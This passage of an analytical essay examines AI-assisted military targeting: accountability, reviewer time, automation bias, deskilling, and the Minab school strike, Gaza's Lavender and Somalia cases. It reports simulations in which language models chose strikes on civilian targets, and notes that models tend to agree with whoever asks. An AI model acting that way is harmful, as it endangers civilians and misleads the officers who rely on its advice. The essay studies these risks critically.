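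The commander may be responsible. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor. The committee concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify them. A commander can therefore approve the strike on the tanker in good faith and still fail in his duty, for example if he knew the software often mislabelled tankers but ordered no extra check. He is also criminally responsible for war crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and didn't try to prevent or punish them.

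The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is convicted. It may owe compensation for a violation caused by a series of small failures, even if each person involved did roughly what their job required. The organisation also makes decisions that no analyst can correct, such as buying a system before anyone has tested it properly. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory for decision-support systems. According to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), a Joint Chiefs manual on developing targets already warns that a lack of "due diligence" can have harmful strategic consequences.

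The supplier is the hardest to hold to account. If it knew its model confused tankers with launchers and didn't say so, it shares the moral blame. Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflict zones. But the principles aren't binding law, and American courts protect contractors from many lawsuits over equipment built to the government's specifications. A supplier can also answer, sometimes correctly, that the military chose the data and set the score at which the system nominates a target.

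Naming one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would stop everyone from blaming someone else, but it could also put the blame on an officer who had little control over the result. To divide responsibility for the tanker fairly, investigators would need to know which version of the model produced the label, who set the required score, what the supplier had disclosed about errors, and what the analyst saw on her screen and for how long. If nobody kept those records, whoever signed the approval will tend to get the blame.

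## What does machine speed do to human checking?

An analyst can question a label only if she has time to look at the picture. The more nominations reach her in a shift, the less time she has for each, and software such as Maven can increase nominations much faster than a headquarters can train analysts. The software can also save her time by collecting the pictures and reports she used to find herself. Whether a faster system improves or worsens checking therefore depends largely on how the headquarters uses the time saved.

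### Why armed forces want speed

The most practical reason for speed is that targets move. If a launcher parks under trees for 40 minutes, a process that takes an hour will miss it, however careful the staff are. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson expected many targets in the war with Iran to be on the move or missing from the lists planners had made in advance.

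Armed forces also worry about the opponent's pace. Much American thinking on this goes back to John Boyd, who described air combat in the Korean War as a loop of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), US doctrine took from Boyd the idea that success often depends on completing this loop faster and more accurately than the enemy. Sales pitches can leave out accuracy. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says a system that cuts the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

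Missile defence is the clearest case for speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators he hoped a space-based interceptor would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile splits into decoys and several munitions. No staff could properly review a target nomination in that time. But the argument for speed is weak when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael also said autonomous systems carry different levels of risk. Manson told Hendrix that the US military would probably accept more mistakes from algorithms at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians.

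The third reason is staff time. In one example from Maven's early days, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War, and that one person did equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the Iran war. This is a supplier's claim about its own product. If it is literally true, that person had about five minutes per target, even working 12 hours a day for 14 days.

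The claim that AI can free up staff time is hard to dispute. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for urgent policy attention to AI targeting, acknowledges that AI can process information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Staff who no longer copy coordinates between spreadsheets could ask harder questions, such as whether destroying launchers is helping to achieve the war's aims. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, told Manson that he wanted AI to help with questions and preparation as well as targeting.

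### Faster evidence or more decisions?

Suppose an analyst spends 30 minutes on each nomination, 25 collecting pictures and reports and 5 judging them. Software then cuts the collecting to 5 minutes. If she gets the same number of nominations, she now has 25 minutes to judge each one. If she gets three times as many, she has 10 minutes for each, which leaves the same 5 minutes for judgement. If she gets five times as many, she has 6 minutes for each and only 1 minute for judgement. The software is equally good in all three cases, so her time for judgement depends on how many nominations her superiors send her.

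Some software also takes over part of the judging. Drinkall separates tools that help people observe and orient, such as a ground station that assembles battlefield data, from tools that suggest courses of action and so influence the decision itself. He puts Maven in the second group, although it clearly does both. Tools in the first group mostly save the analyst time on fetching information, while those in the second also replace some of the thinking she used to do.

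Planners seem to be moving towards the second kind. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said planners in the Iran war had gone beyond using AI to propose a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. He called that task "pretty simple" and said they were now asking AI to help them decide.

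Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders answer such worries by distinguishing AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is real, but it doesn't settle how much checking happens. An officer with one minute per target formally controls the decision but has little time to check it. In 2023 and 2024 Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision process where a human took part. With Maven's help, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike.

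### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

The number of decisions could rise sharply, judging by Manson's figures for Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The system before Maven could process fewer than 100 a day, according to Frognews' *Четири клика до смъртта*, a Bulgarian adaptation of a New Yorker article about Manson's book.

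These numbers look more like estimates than counts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, traces the fivefold figure to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. The numbers also match the tenfold and fivefold gains in speed cited earlier.

The accounts also disagree on what the 5,000 figure measures. GZERO Media writes that Maven can "process" that many targets, while the review describes America as identifying and hitting them. In the Iran war, US forces were striking a steady 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax. The 5,000 is therefore best read as a capacity. Reviewers may still have been short of time, because they may have examined many more nominations than the force struck. The initial list of candidates can be long. Ukraine's Avengers software can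 identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 1,700 a day, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline*.

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. The clicking alone doesn't prove automation bias, because accepting quickly might be reasonable if he had already checked several hundred labels and found nearly all of them right, especially if further checks came before any strike. It is still worrying that he couldn't see the machine's reasons, because he had little chance of noticing when they were bad. One man's story also can't show how common his experience is.

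Manson told Bateman that the language models are speeding up the processes that lead to a quick decision, not finding these targets. Staff discover conflicts between reports partly by searching and comparing them. They lose nothing if a model does the comparison well, but if its summary obscures a conflict, they save time by skipping a check.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. They have 14.4 minutes for each nomination if there are 1,000 a day, and 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000. Suppose 2 percent of nominations are wrong, and the reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones at the slower pace but only 50 percent at the faster pace.

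| | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day, same catch rate | 5,000 a day, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per nomination | 14.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 20 | 50 |

The number of errors that get through rises from 4 to 50, a 12.5-fold increase. The fivefold rise in volume would bring it to 20 even if reviewers still caught the same share of errors. But they now miss half of the errors instead of a fifth, which multiplies the number by a further 2.5. To keep it at 4, they would have to catch 96 percent of the errors while spending a fifth as long on each nomination.

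The volume effect follows from arithmetic as long as the share of wrong nominations stays the same. The fall in the catch rate from 80 to 50 percent is a guess, and it accounts for 30 of the 46 extra errors. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, so outsiders have no measured catch rate to use instead.

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment gives only rough evidence about the catch rate. People were only slightly more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, but the experiment counted changed answers, not errors caught. Each person also judged only ten aircraft, while each reviewer in the example above judges 250 nominations a day. Fatigue could make the catch rate fall much more, or reviewers could get quicker with practice and the rate could fall very little.

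The 2 percent is also a guess, and a better system might lower it. If only 8 of the 5,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers who caught half of them would let 4 through, the same number as at the slower pace. Supporters of Maven claim that AI makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had improved accuracy or reduced harm. The claim is therefore unproven, but this doesn't show that Maven made targeting less accurate.

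The example also assumes that reviewers divide their time evenly, which a sensible headquarters wouldn't do. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 nominations are easy, such as armoured vehicles in an empty desert, and each takes one minute. That leaves 10.4 minutes for each of the other 1,000, nearly as long as reviewers had before. This works only if someone sorts the nominations correctly. A water tanker that the software labels as a launcher with high confidence would probably end up in the easy pile.

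Otherwise the headquarters can add people or accept fewer nominations. Spending 14.4 minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 100 reviewers, which would use up much of the staff saving that makes Maven attractive. The Army's goal of a thousand targeting decisions an hour would leave 20 reviewers 72 seconds for each. In that time a reviewer could still usefully check a nomination of vehicles in a desert, but hardly one of a man whom the software has picked out from phone records.

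### What did witnesses tell Congress?

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions.

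The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so members didn't hear from the organisations that could say how long reviewers take. The warning is consistent with the arithmetic, but it is expert opinion about a risk rather than a measurement of what happens in a headquarters.

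Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, has raised concerns about pace, as human rights groups have. At the May hearing where Michael described the interceptor, she said that the Pentagon was integrating AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the directive needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could do and partly because of lessons from Iran.

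Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm each target. She also thinks these systems could improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data and let investigators trace it. If she is right, the Pentagon may already have much of the data it needs to calculate its review times.

### What can a person notice in three minutes?

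Three minutes is sometimes long enough for a human check. An analyst who has looked at thousands of launchers may recognise a situation as quickly as Klein's fire commanders did. Under time pressure, the main thing she can add is a sense that something doesn't fit. If a truck under the trees has a long tube on its back but people are queuing beside it with cans, she may feel uneasy before she can say why. That feeling deserves weight only if she has had the practice and feedback that reliable intuition requires.

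She also needs to see the raw evidence. People testing Maven's first algorithms had to choose whether to mark a person on the screen with a box or a blob. A blob could hide an object on his shoulder, which might be a weapon. An analyst who sees only a coloured icon and a score has even less evidence, so although she can disagree with the score, she cannot notice details such as the cans.

A good argument for shared maps like Maven's is that they can make a mistake visible in seconds if someone is looking for it. Manson recounts a case from Afghanistan in 2001, in which American troops called in a strike with a device whose battery had run out. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A person could easily miss this error in a row of digits, but might have spotted it at once on a map that also showed friendly troops.

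An analyst who feels uneasy must be free to stop the process. Frognews reports that Maven can take a target from identification to destruction in four clicks. In its summary of the scholar Kevin Baker's argument, people form judgements during what reformers dismiss as bureaucratic slowness or friction. When an organisation shortens the time for a decision, he argues, the friction remains but people stop noticing it.

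Baker is partly right. Some delays are pure waste, such as waiting for a spreadsheet that is already out of date. But while one officer waited for a reply, another sometimes had time to look again. A headquarters could preserve that second look by requiring someone to check the original image before anyone nominates a person as a target, and by giving every analyst a button that puts a target on hold without an explanation or a penalty.

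### Do people lose the skill of checking?

Even a system that is right more often than the staff could do damage over time if they stop practising the judgement they need when it fails. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, call this "moral deskilling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They build their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle held that people acquire this ability through practice, so an officer who defers to software every day may become skilled at deferring instead.

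Ringquist and Thompson accept that AI can reduce bias and improve decisions, and they think an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence. They worry that good results could hide the loss of skill until the system is unavailable or wrong. But they support this with argument alone and don't compare officers' judgement before and after a unit adopted AI, so they can't say how fast the skill fades or whether it fades at all.

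Older aviation research is consistent with the worry that people lose the habit of checking for problems themselves, but doesn't confirm it. In Mosier's research, experienced pilots missed more of the problems that the equipment didn't flag. They may have lost that habit, or they may have trusted the equipment more after years in which it worked.

New analysts may face a bigger problem than experienced ones. An interpreter who spent ten years finding launchers in unmarked pictures can lose that skill, but may recover it with practice. A recruit who has only seen pictures where software has drawn yellow boxes may never develop it. She would still count as the human check on the machine, and in a few years she might be training others.

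Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers learn staff work both with and without AI, and that training with AI include training against overreliance. Any force that expects jamming or a lost connection would want officers who can work without AI anyway. A unit could also check whether it has a problem by giving analysts a batch of unmarked images twice a year and comparing the scores of those who use the software daily with the scores of those who rarely do.

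### Do language models narrow a staff's thinking?

Skill can also fade in planning, where critics fear that a staff with a language model will consider fewer possibilities. One reason to expect this is that, as Manson notes, these models tend to agree with the person who asks. An officer who asks how best to strike the launchers at a crossroads will probably get several ways to strike them. The answer may leave out the option of watching the launchers for a day, which could reveal the depot that supplies them. Because the answer arrives quickly and reads well, a tired staff may not look for alternatives.

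Drinkall's simulations give some idea of what such models might propose. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects in some of them. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Drinkall also scored the chosen actions for civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

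These models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. But the gap between Llama and Gemini suggests that two headquarters could ask different models the same question and get plans with very different risks to civilians, without either knowing what the other model would have produced. If every headquarters used the same model, its blind spots would affect all their plans.

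None of this tests the claim about staffs, because the simulations included no human staff. A fair test would also compare staffs using a model with staffs working without one. Klein's fire commanders usually thought of only one option without any software, and a hurried staff may not do much better. A model that offers five options, two of them sensible, could help them consider more than one. It could also help if an officer asked it to find faults in the staff's favourite plan instead of improving it.

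An exercise could settle much of this. Several staffs would get the same problem, half with a language model and half without. A third group could write down its own options before opening the model. Independent officers would count the distinct options and serious objections each staff raised. If the third group did best, the remedy, writing down options first, would take a headquarters only a few minutes per plan.

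## What has happened when these systems were used in war?

Wars can't be rerun like exercises, so outsiders have to work out what AI contributed to a strike from satellite pictures, lists of the dead, anonymous officials' accounts and their own inferences. These don't deserve equal weight. The fullest evidence concerns an American strike on a school in Iran. Much less is public about what the software did in any particular strike in Gaza or Somalia.

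### How American missiles came to hit a school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, none older than 13.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. But the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found it responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The Pentagon has not released the full inquiry. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

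Satellite pictures show how the failure began. The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. In the pictures Bloomberg analysed, the separating walls appear complete by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings are visible in 2018. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the conversion to more than a decade ago. The dates differ a little, but a clear picture from 2018 or later would have shown a school.

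The evidence about what happened inside the American military is anonymous testimony. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. But the analyst's tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, as The Decoder also reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label therefore still marked the building as military when Central Command received it. Central Command's officers created the target coordinates. The agency had long paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, which may be why nobody had corrected the label.

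When the agency's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March investigators still didn't know who had failed to do this, or why. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier report that targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the playground visible in 2018. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported or too unclear to show the changes, or perhaps nobody examined them closely.

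Officials told Bloomberg that time was also short. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old label and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

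Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few staff were left and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, but no rule required them.

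### What part did AI play?

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the account is right, they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the information was sound, when Maven may not have been checking it at all. This is an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft experiments couldn't measure.

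Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting weak intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies. After the strike, Palantir built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some staff had apparently assumed that Maven already did this.

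Palantir's defence is partly reasonable. Nothing public suggests that a model mistook a school for a barracks. People had labelled the building as military years earlier and later failed to correct the label. But a supplier whose product is central to targeting should expect users to guess at what it checks. A plain notice beside each target, such as "nobody has verified this building's use since 2016", would have made users much less likely to guess wrong.

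In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was the likelier cause. Both this and the September account can be true. The software didn't create the false label, but people's faith in the software could have removed a reason to check it. The September claim that people trusted Maven too much is still the weaker of the two main findings, because it comes from Bloomberg's informants alone, whereas both newspapers' informants described the outdated label. The many later articles that repeat the claim add no new witnesses. Officials in an inquiry may also find it easier to criticise software and staffing cuts than named colleagues.

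Less is known about Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Times writes that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used his company's software in the targeting decision. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude was used on the Minab site.

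### What the governments and the UN have concluded

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard's base. A senior official told Bloomberg that the country does not target civilians and referred to the continuing inquiry.

In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and it considered this worse than negligence. Its conclusion about verification doesn't depend on what Maven did. Hindustan Times reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in the town of Lamerd that day amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though the finding isn't binding. The White House responded that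 the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

For several months, officials have described the inquiry as nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation continued. A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar provision. The account above could change in important ways once the report is released.

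### Which check would have stopped the strike?

Several people had a chance to stop the strike, but most of them probably lacked the information they needed to do so. A lawyer or commander who saw "Revolutionary Guard facility" beside a set of coordinates had little reason to object unless they asked how old the information was. A crew that launches a cruise missile from far away works from coordinates and can't see a playground. The civilian harm team might have noticed the school, since its job was to map the surroundings, but according to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether the team's review would have been enough.

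Acting on the 2019 note would have corrected the error at its source, seven years before anyone was under time pressure. That would have required a link between two databases and a person responsible for following up. It also depended on some luck, because an analyst had to notice the change. Other buildings on the target list may have changed without anyone writing a note.

The check most likely to have worked was for one person to look at a recent picture of the building and ask what it was now used for. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that recent imagery clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Amnesty and several news organisations, with far fewer resources than the Pentagon, quickly verified after the attack that the building had been a school for years.

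This check was also practical. At ten minutes per target, 14 people could check 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. Software without machine learning could have enforced the check, using a date field and a rule to block approval of any target that nobody had compared with a picture from the past six months.

The check seems more certain to have caught the school in hindsight than it was at the time. The reviewer would have gone through hundreds of real military buildings without knowing that one of them was a school, and someone may have looked and missed it. But a painted playground is easy to see if the reviewer is looking for signs of civilians. A reviewer who is only confirming that a building stands at the given coordinates could easily overlook it.

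### Gaza: a disputed system and a movable bar

At Minab, staff may have trusted software to find mistakes in a target list that people had made, whereas in Gaza, software allegedly helped to make the target lists. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system scores people.

In November 2023 Israel's military said publicly that Gospel allowed it to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, has said that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza a machine produced 100 targets a day, where his forces had previously found about 50 a year. These statements show that software greatly increased the number of targets, but not how good the targets were.

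Most of the allegations about Lavender come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published *Lavender* in April 2024 with +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. It reportedly used features such as frequent changes of phone.

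The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas or another armed group. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks.

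If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, it contained about 3,700 people with little or no connection to an armed group. Abraham doesn't establish how many of the people on the list Israel attacked, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many it killed by mistake. The share of unlawful targets could have been higher than 10 percent. One of his sources said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

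Many of the reported deaths, including those of family members, would have occurred under the army's own rules even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone. The officers said that the army often struck marked men at home, and that in the early weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

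The Guardian has since reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described a machine-learning tool his unit had used in 2021 to find "dangerous" people, based on a list of those already known. This makes the broad denial about prediction harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that Lavender worked in the same way. Both sides could be telling the truth about how targets were checked. Written directives may have required an independent examination while some officers, short of time, only confirmed that the target was male. Outsiders can't tell how common this was without logs of what reviewers opened and for how long.

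Abraham's sources also said that the number of people marked kept changing, because it depended on the score the army required to count someone as a Hamas operative. Commanders therefore decided how much uncertainty to accept. Later reporting has put more emphasis on such choices. In December 2024 The New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. Israel acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had followed the law. If the accounts are accurate, commanders chose the required score, the time for review and the civilian deaths they would accept, and these choices mattered a great deal whether or not the AI was 90 percent accurate.

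### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed. Its developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the study that found no evidence of reduced harm. Somalia therefore looks like a good place to compare strikes before and after AI. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

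| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

The increase in civilian deaths is mostly explained by the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

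The change per strike could also be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), a difference of 6 percentage points. With so few strikes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17. A study would need roughly 600 strikes in each period to detect a difference of this size reliably.

Shabibi points out that a rise in strikes fits Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly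 used private contractors.

The timing of the increase in strikes fits the new rules better than it fits Maven. SpaceWar reports that Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, more than in the previous five years combined. If they fell between April and December, that is nearly four a month. Amnesty counted 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year in the country, which is about the same rate. The pace jumped only in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. On these figures, the first surge began about eight months before the software arrived, and the rate barely changed in the year after.

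The comparison also mixes the two sets of rules. About 16 of its 24 months "before Maven" fell under the stricter rules, while the other 8 and all the months afterwards fell under the looser ones. Starting in April 2017 would be fairer but would leave only eight months before Maven. Wider evidence also suggests that rules matter. An investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much harm commanders were allowed to accept.

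This evidence doesn't show that Maven played no part. Maven may have had little effect in 2018 because it worked badly, and a larger effect later as it improved. Looser rules and more detections could also have reinforced each other, since a commander who is allowed to approve more strikes can use more targets. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes AI assisted, so the 153 could include many such strikes or very few. Shabibi accepts that this secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across a large enough set of cases. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the public figures don't support that claim either.

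AI's role in at least one attack from those years is public. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review.

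If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of object recognition. The mistake was judging the people inside to be a threat, and nobody has shown that this judgement came from the software.

### What data would settle the question?

Published accuracy figures can't show whether AI reduces wrongful strikes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Newer models are probably better, but even a model that recognises every vehicle and building could contribute to a strike like those at Barisha and Minab, where the object was real but people were wrong about who was inside.

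A useful record of each target nomination would show whether AI detected the target, ranked it or summarised the intelligence about it, and which version of the software did so. It would also show the age of the newest picture, how long the reviewer spent, what they decided, and how many civilian deaths were expected and later found. Rejected nominations would need records too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

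Someone must then establish who died, using the same method for every strike, which is difficult. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there since 2007 killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed 5. Even Airwars' figures vary with the standard of evidence. The 25 and 79 deaths in the Maven comparison total 104 in four years, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign. The study therefore probably includes reports that the older page graded as weaker, or deaths that researchers added later.

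Official counts of civilian deaths depend on which reports the military investigates, so they can miss wrongful strikes. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In the Iran war, however, the head of Central Command told a Senate hearing that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties outside Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). Iranian opposition media had by then documented 1,701 civilian deaths.

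Analysts would also need to compare strikes on similar targets, in the same war and under the same rules. If officers use AI mostly for hurried strikes on moving targets, those strikes will go wrong more often than planned attacks on bunkers, even if the software helps. A fair comparison would be possible when a new version of the software reaches some headquarters a few months before others, provided the rules for strikes don't change at the same time.

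Analysts should count wrongful strikes both as a share of all strikes and as a total. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes without AI, and 5 percent hit the wrong target. It then carries out 3,000 strikes with AI, and 3 percent hit the wrong target. Each strike is less likely to be wrong, but the number of wrong strikes has risen from 50 to 90. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the additional strikes were necessary, which error rates don't measure.

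Analysts would need about 1,500 strikes with AI and 1,500 without to reliably detect a fall from 5 to 3 percent. The campaign in Somalia was far too small for this, but the war with Iran involved more than 1,000 strikes on its first day. The Pentagon could publish monthly totals of AI-assisted strikes, rejected nominations and civilian deaths without revealing any target's location.

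## How do military organisations handle a system that performs badly at first?

Detection software often works badly when a force first uses it, and military units have responded differently. In Somalia, American special operators disconnected Project Maven's first detectors. The XVIII Airborne Corps had a poor first trial of Maven in 2020 but kept working on it, and by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. The corps seems to have chosen better, but neither group could have known this at the time, because a system's results in the first month can look the same whether or not it will later improve.

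### Why early versions fail

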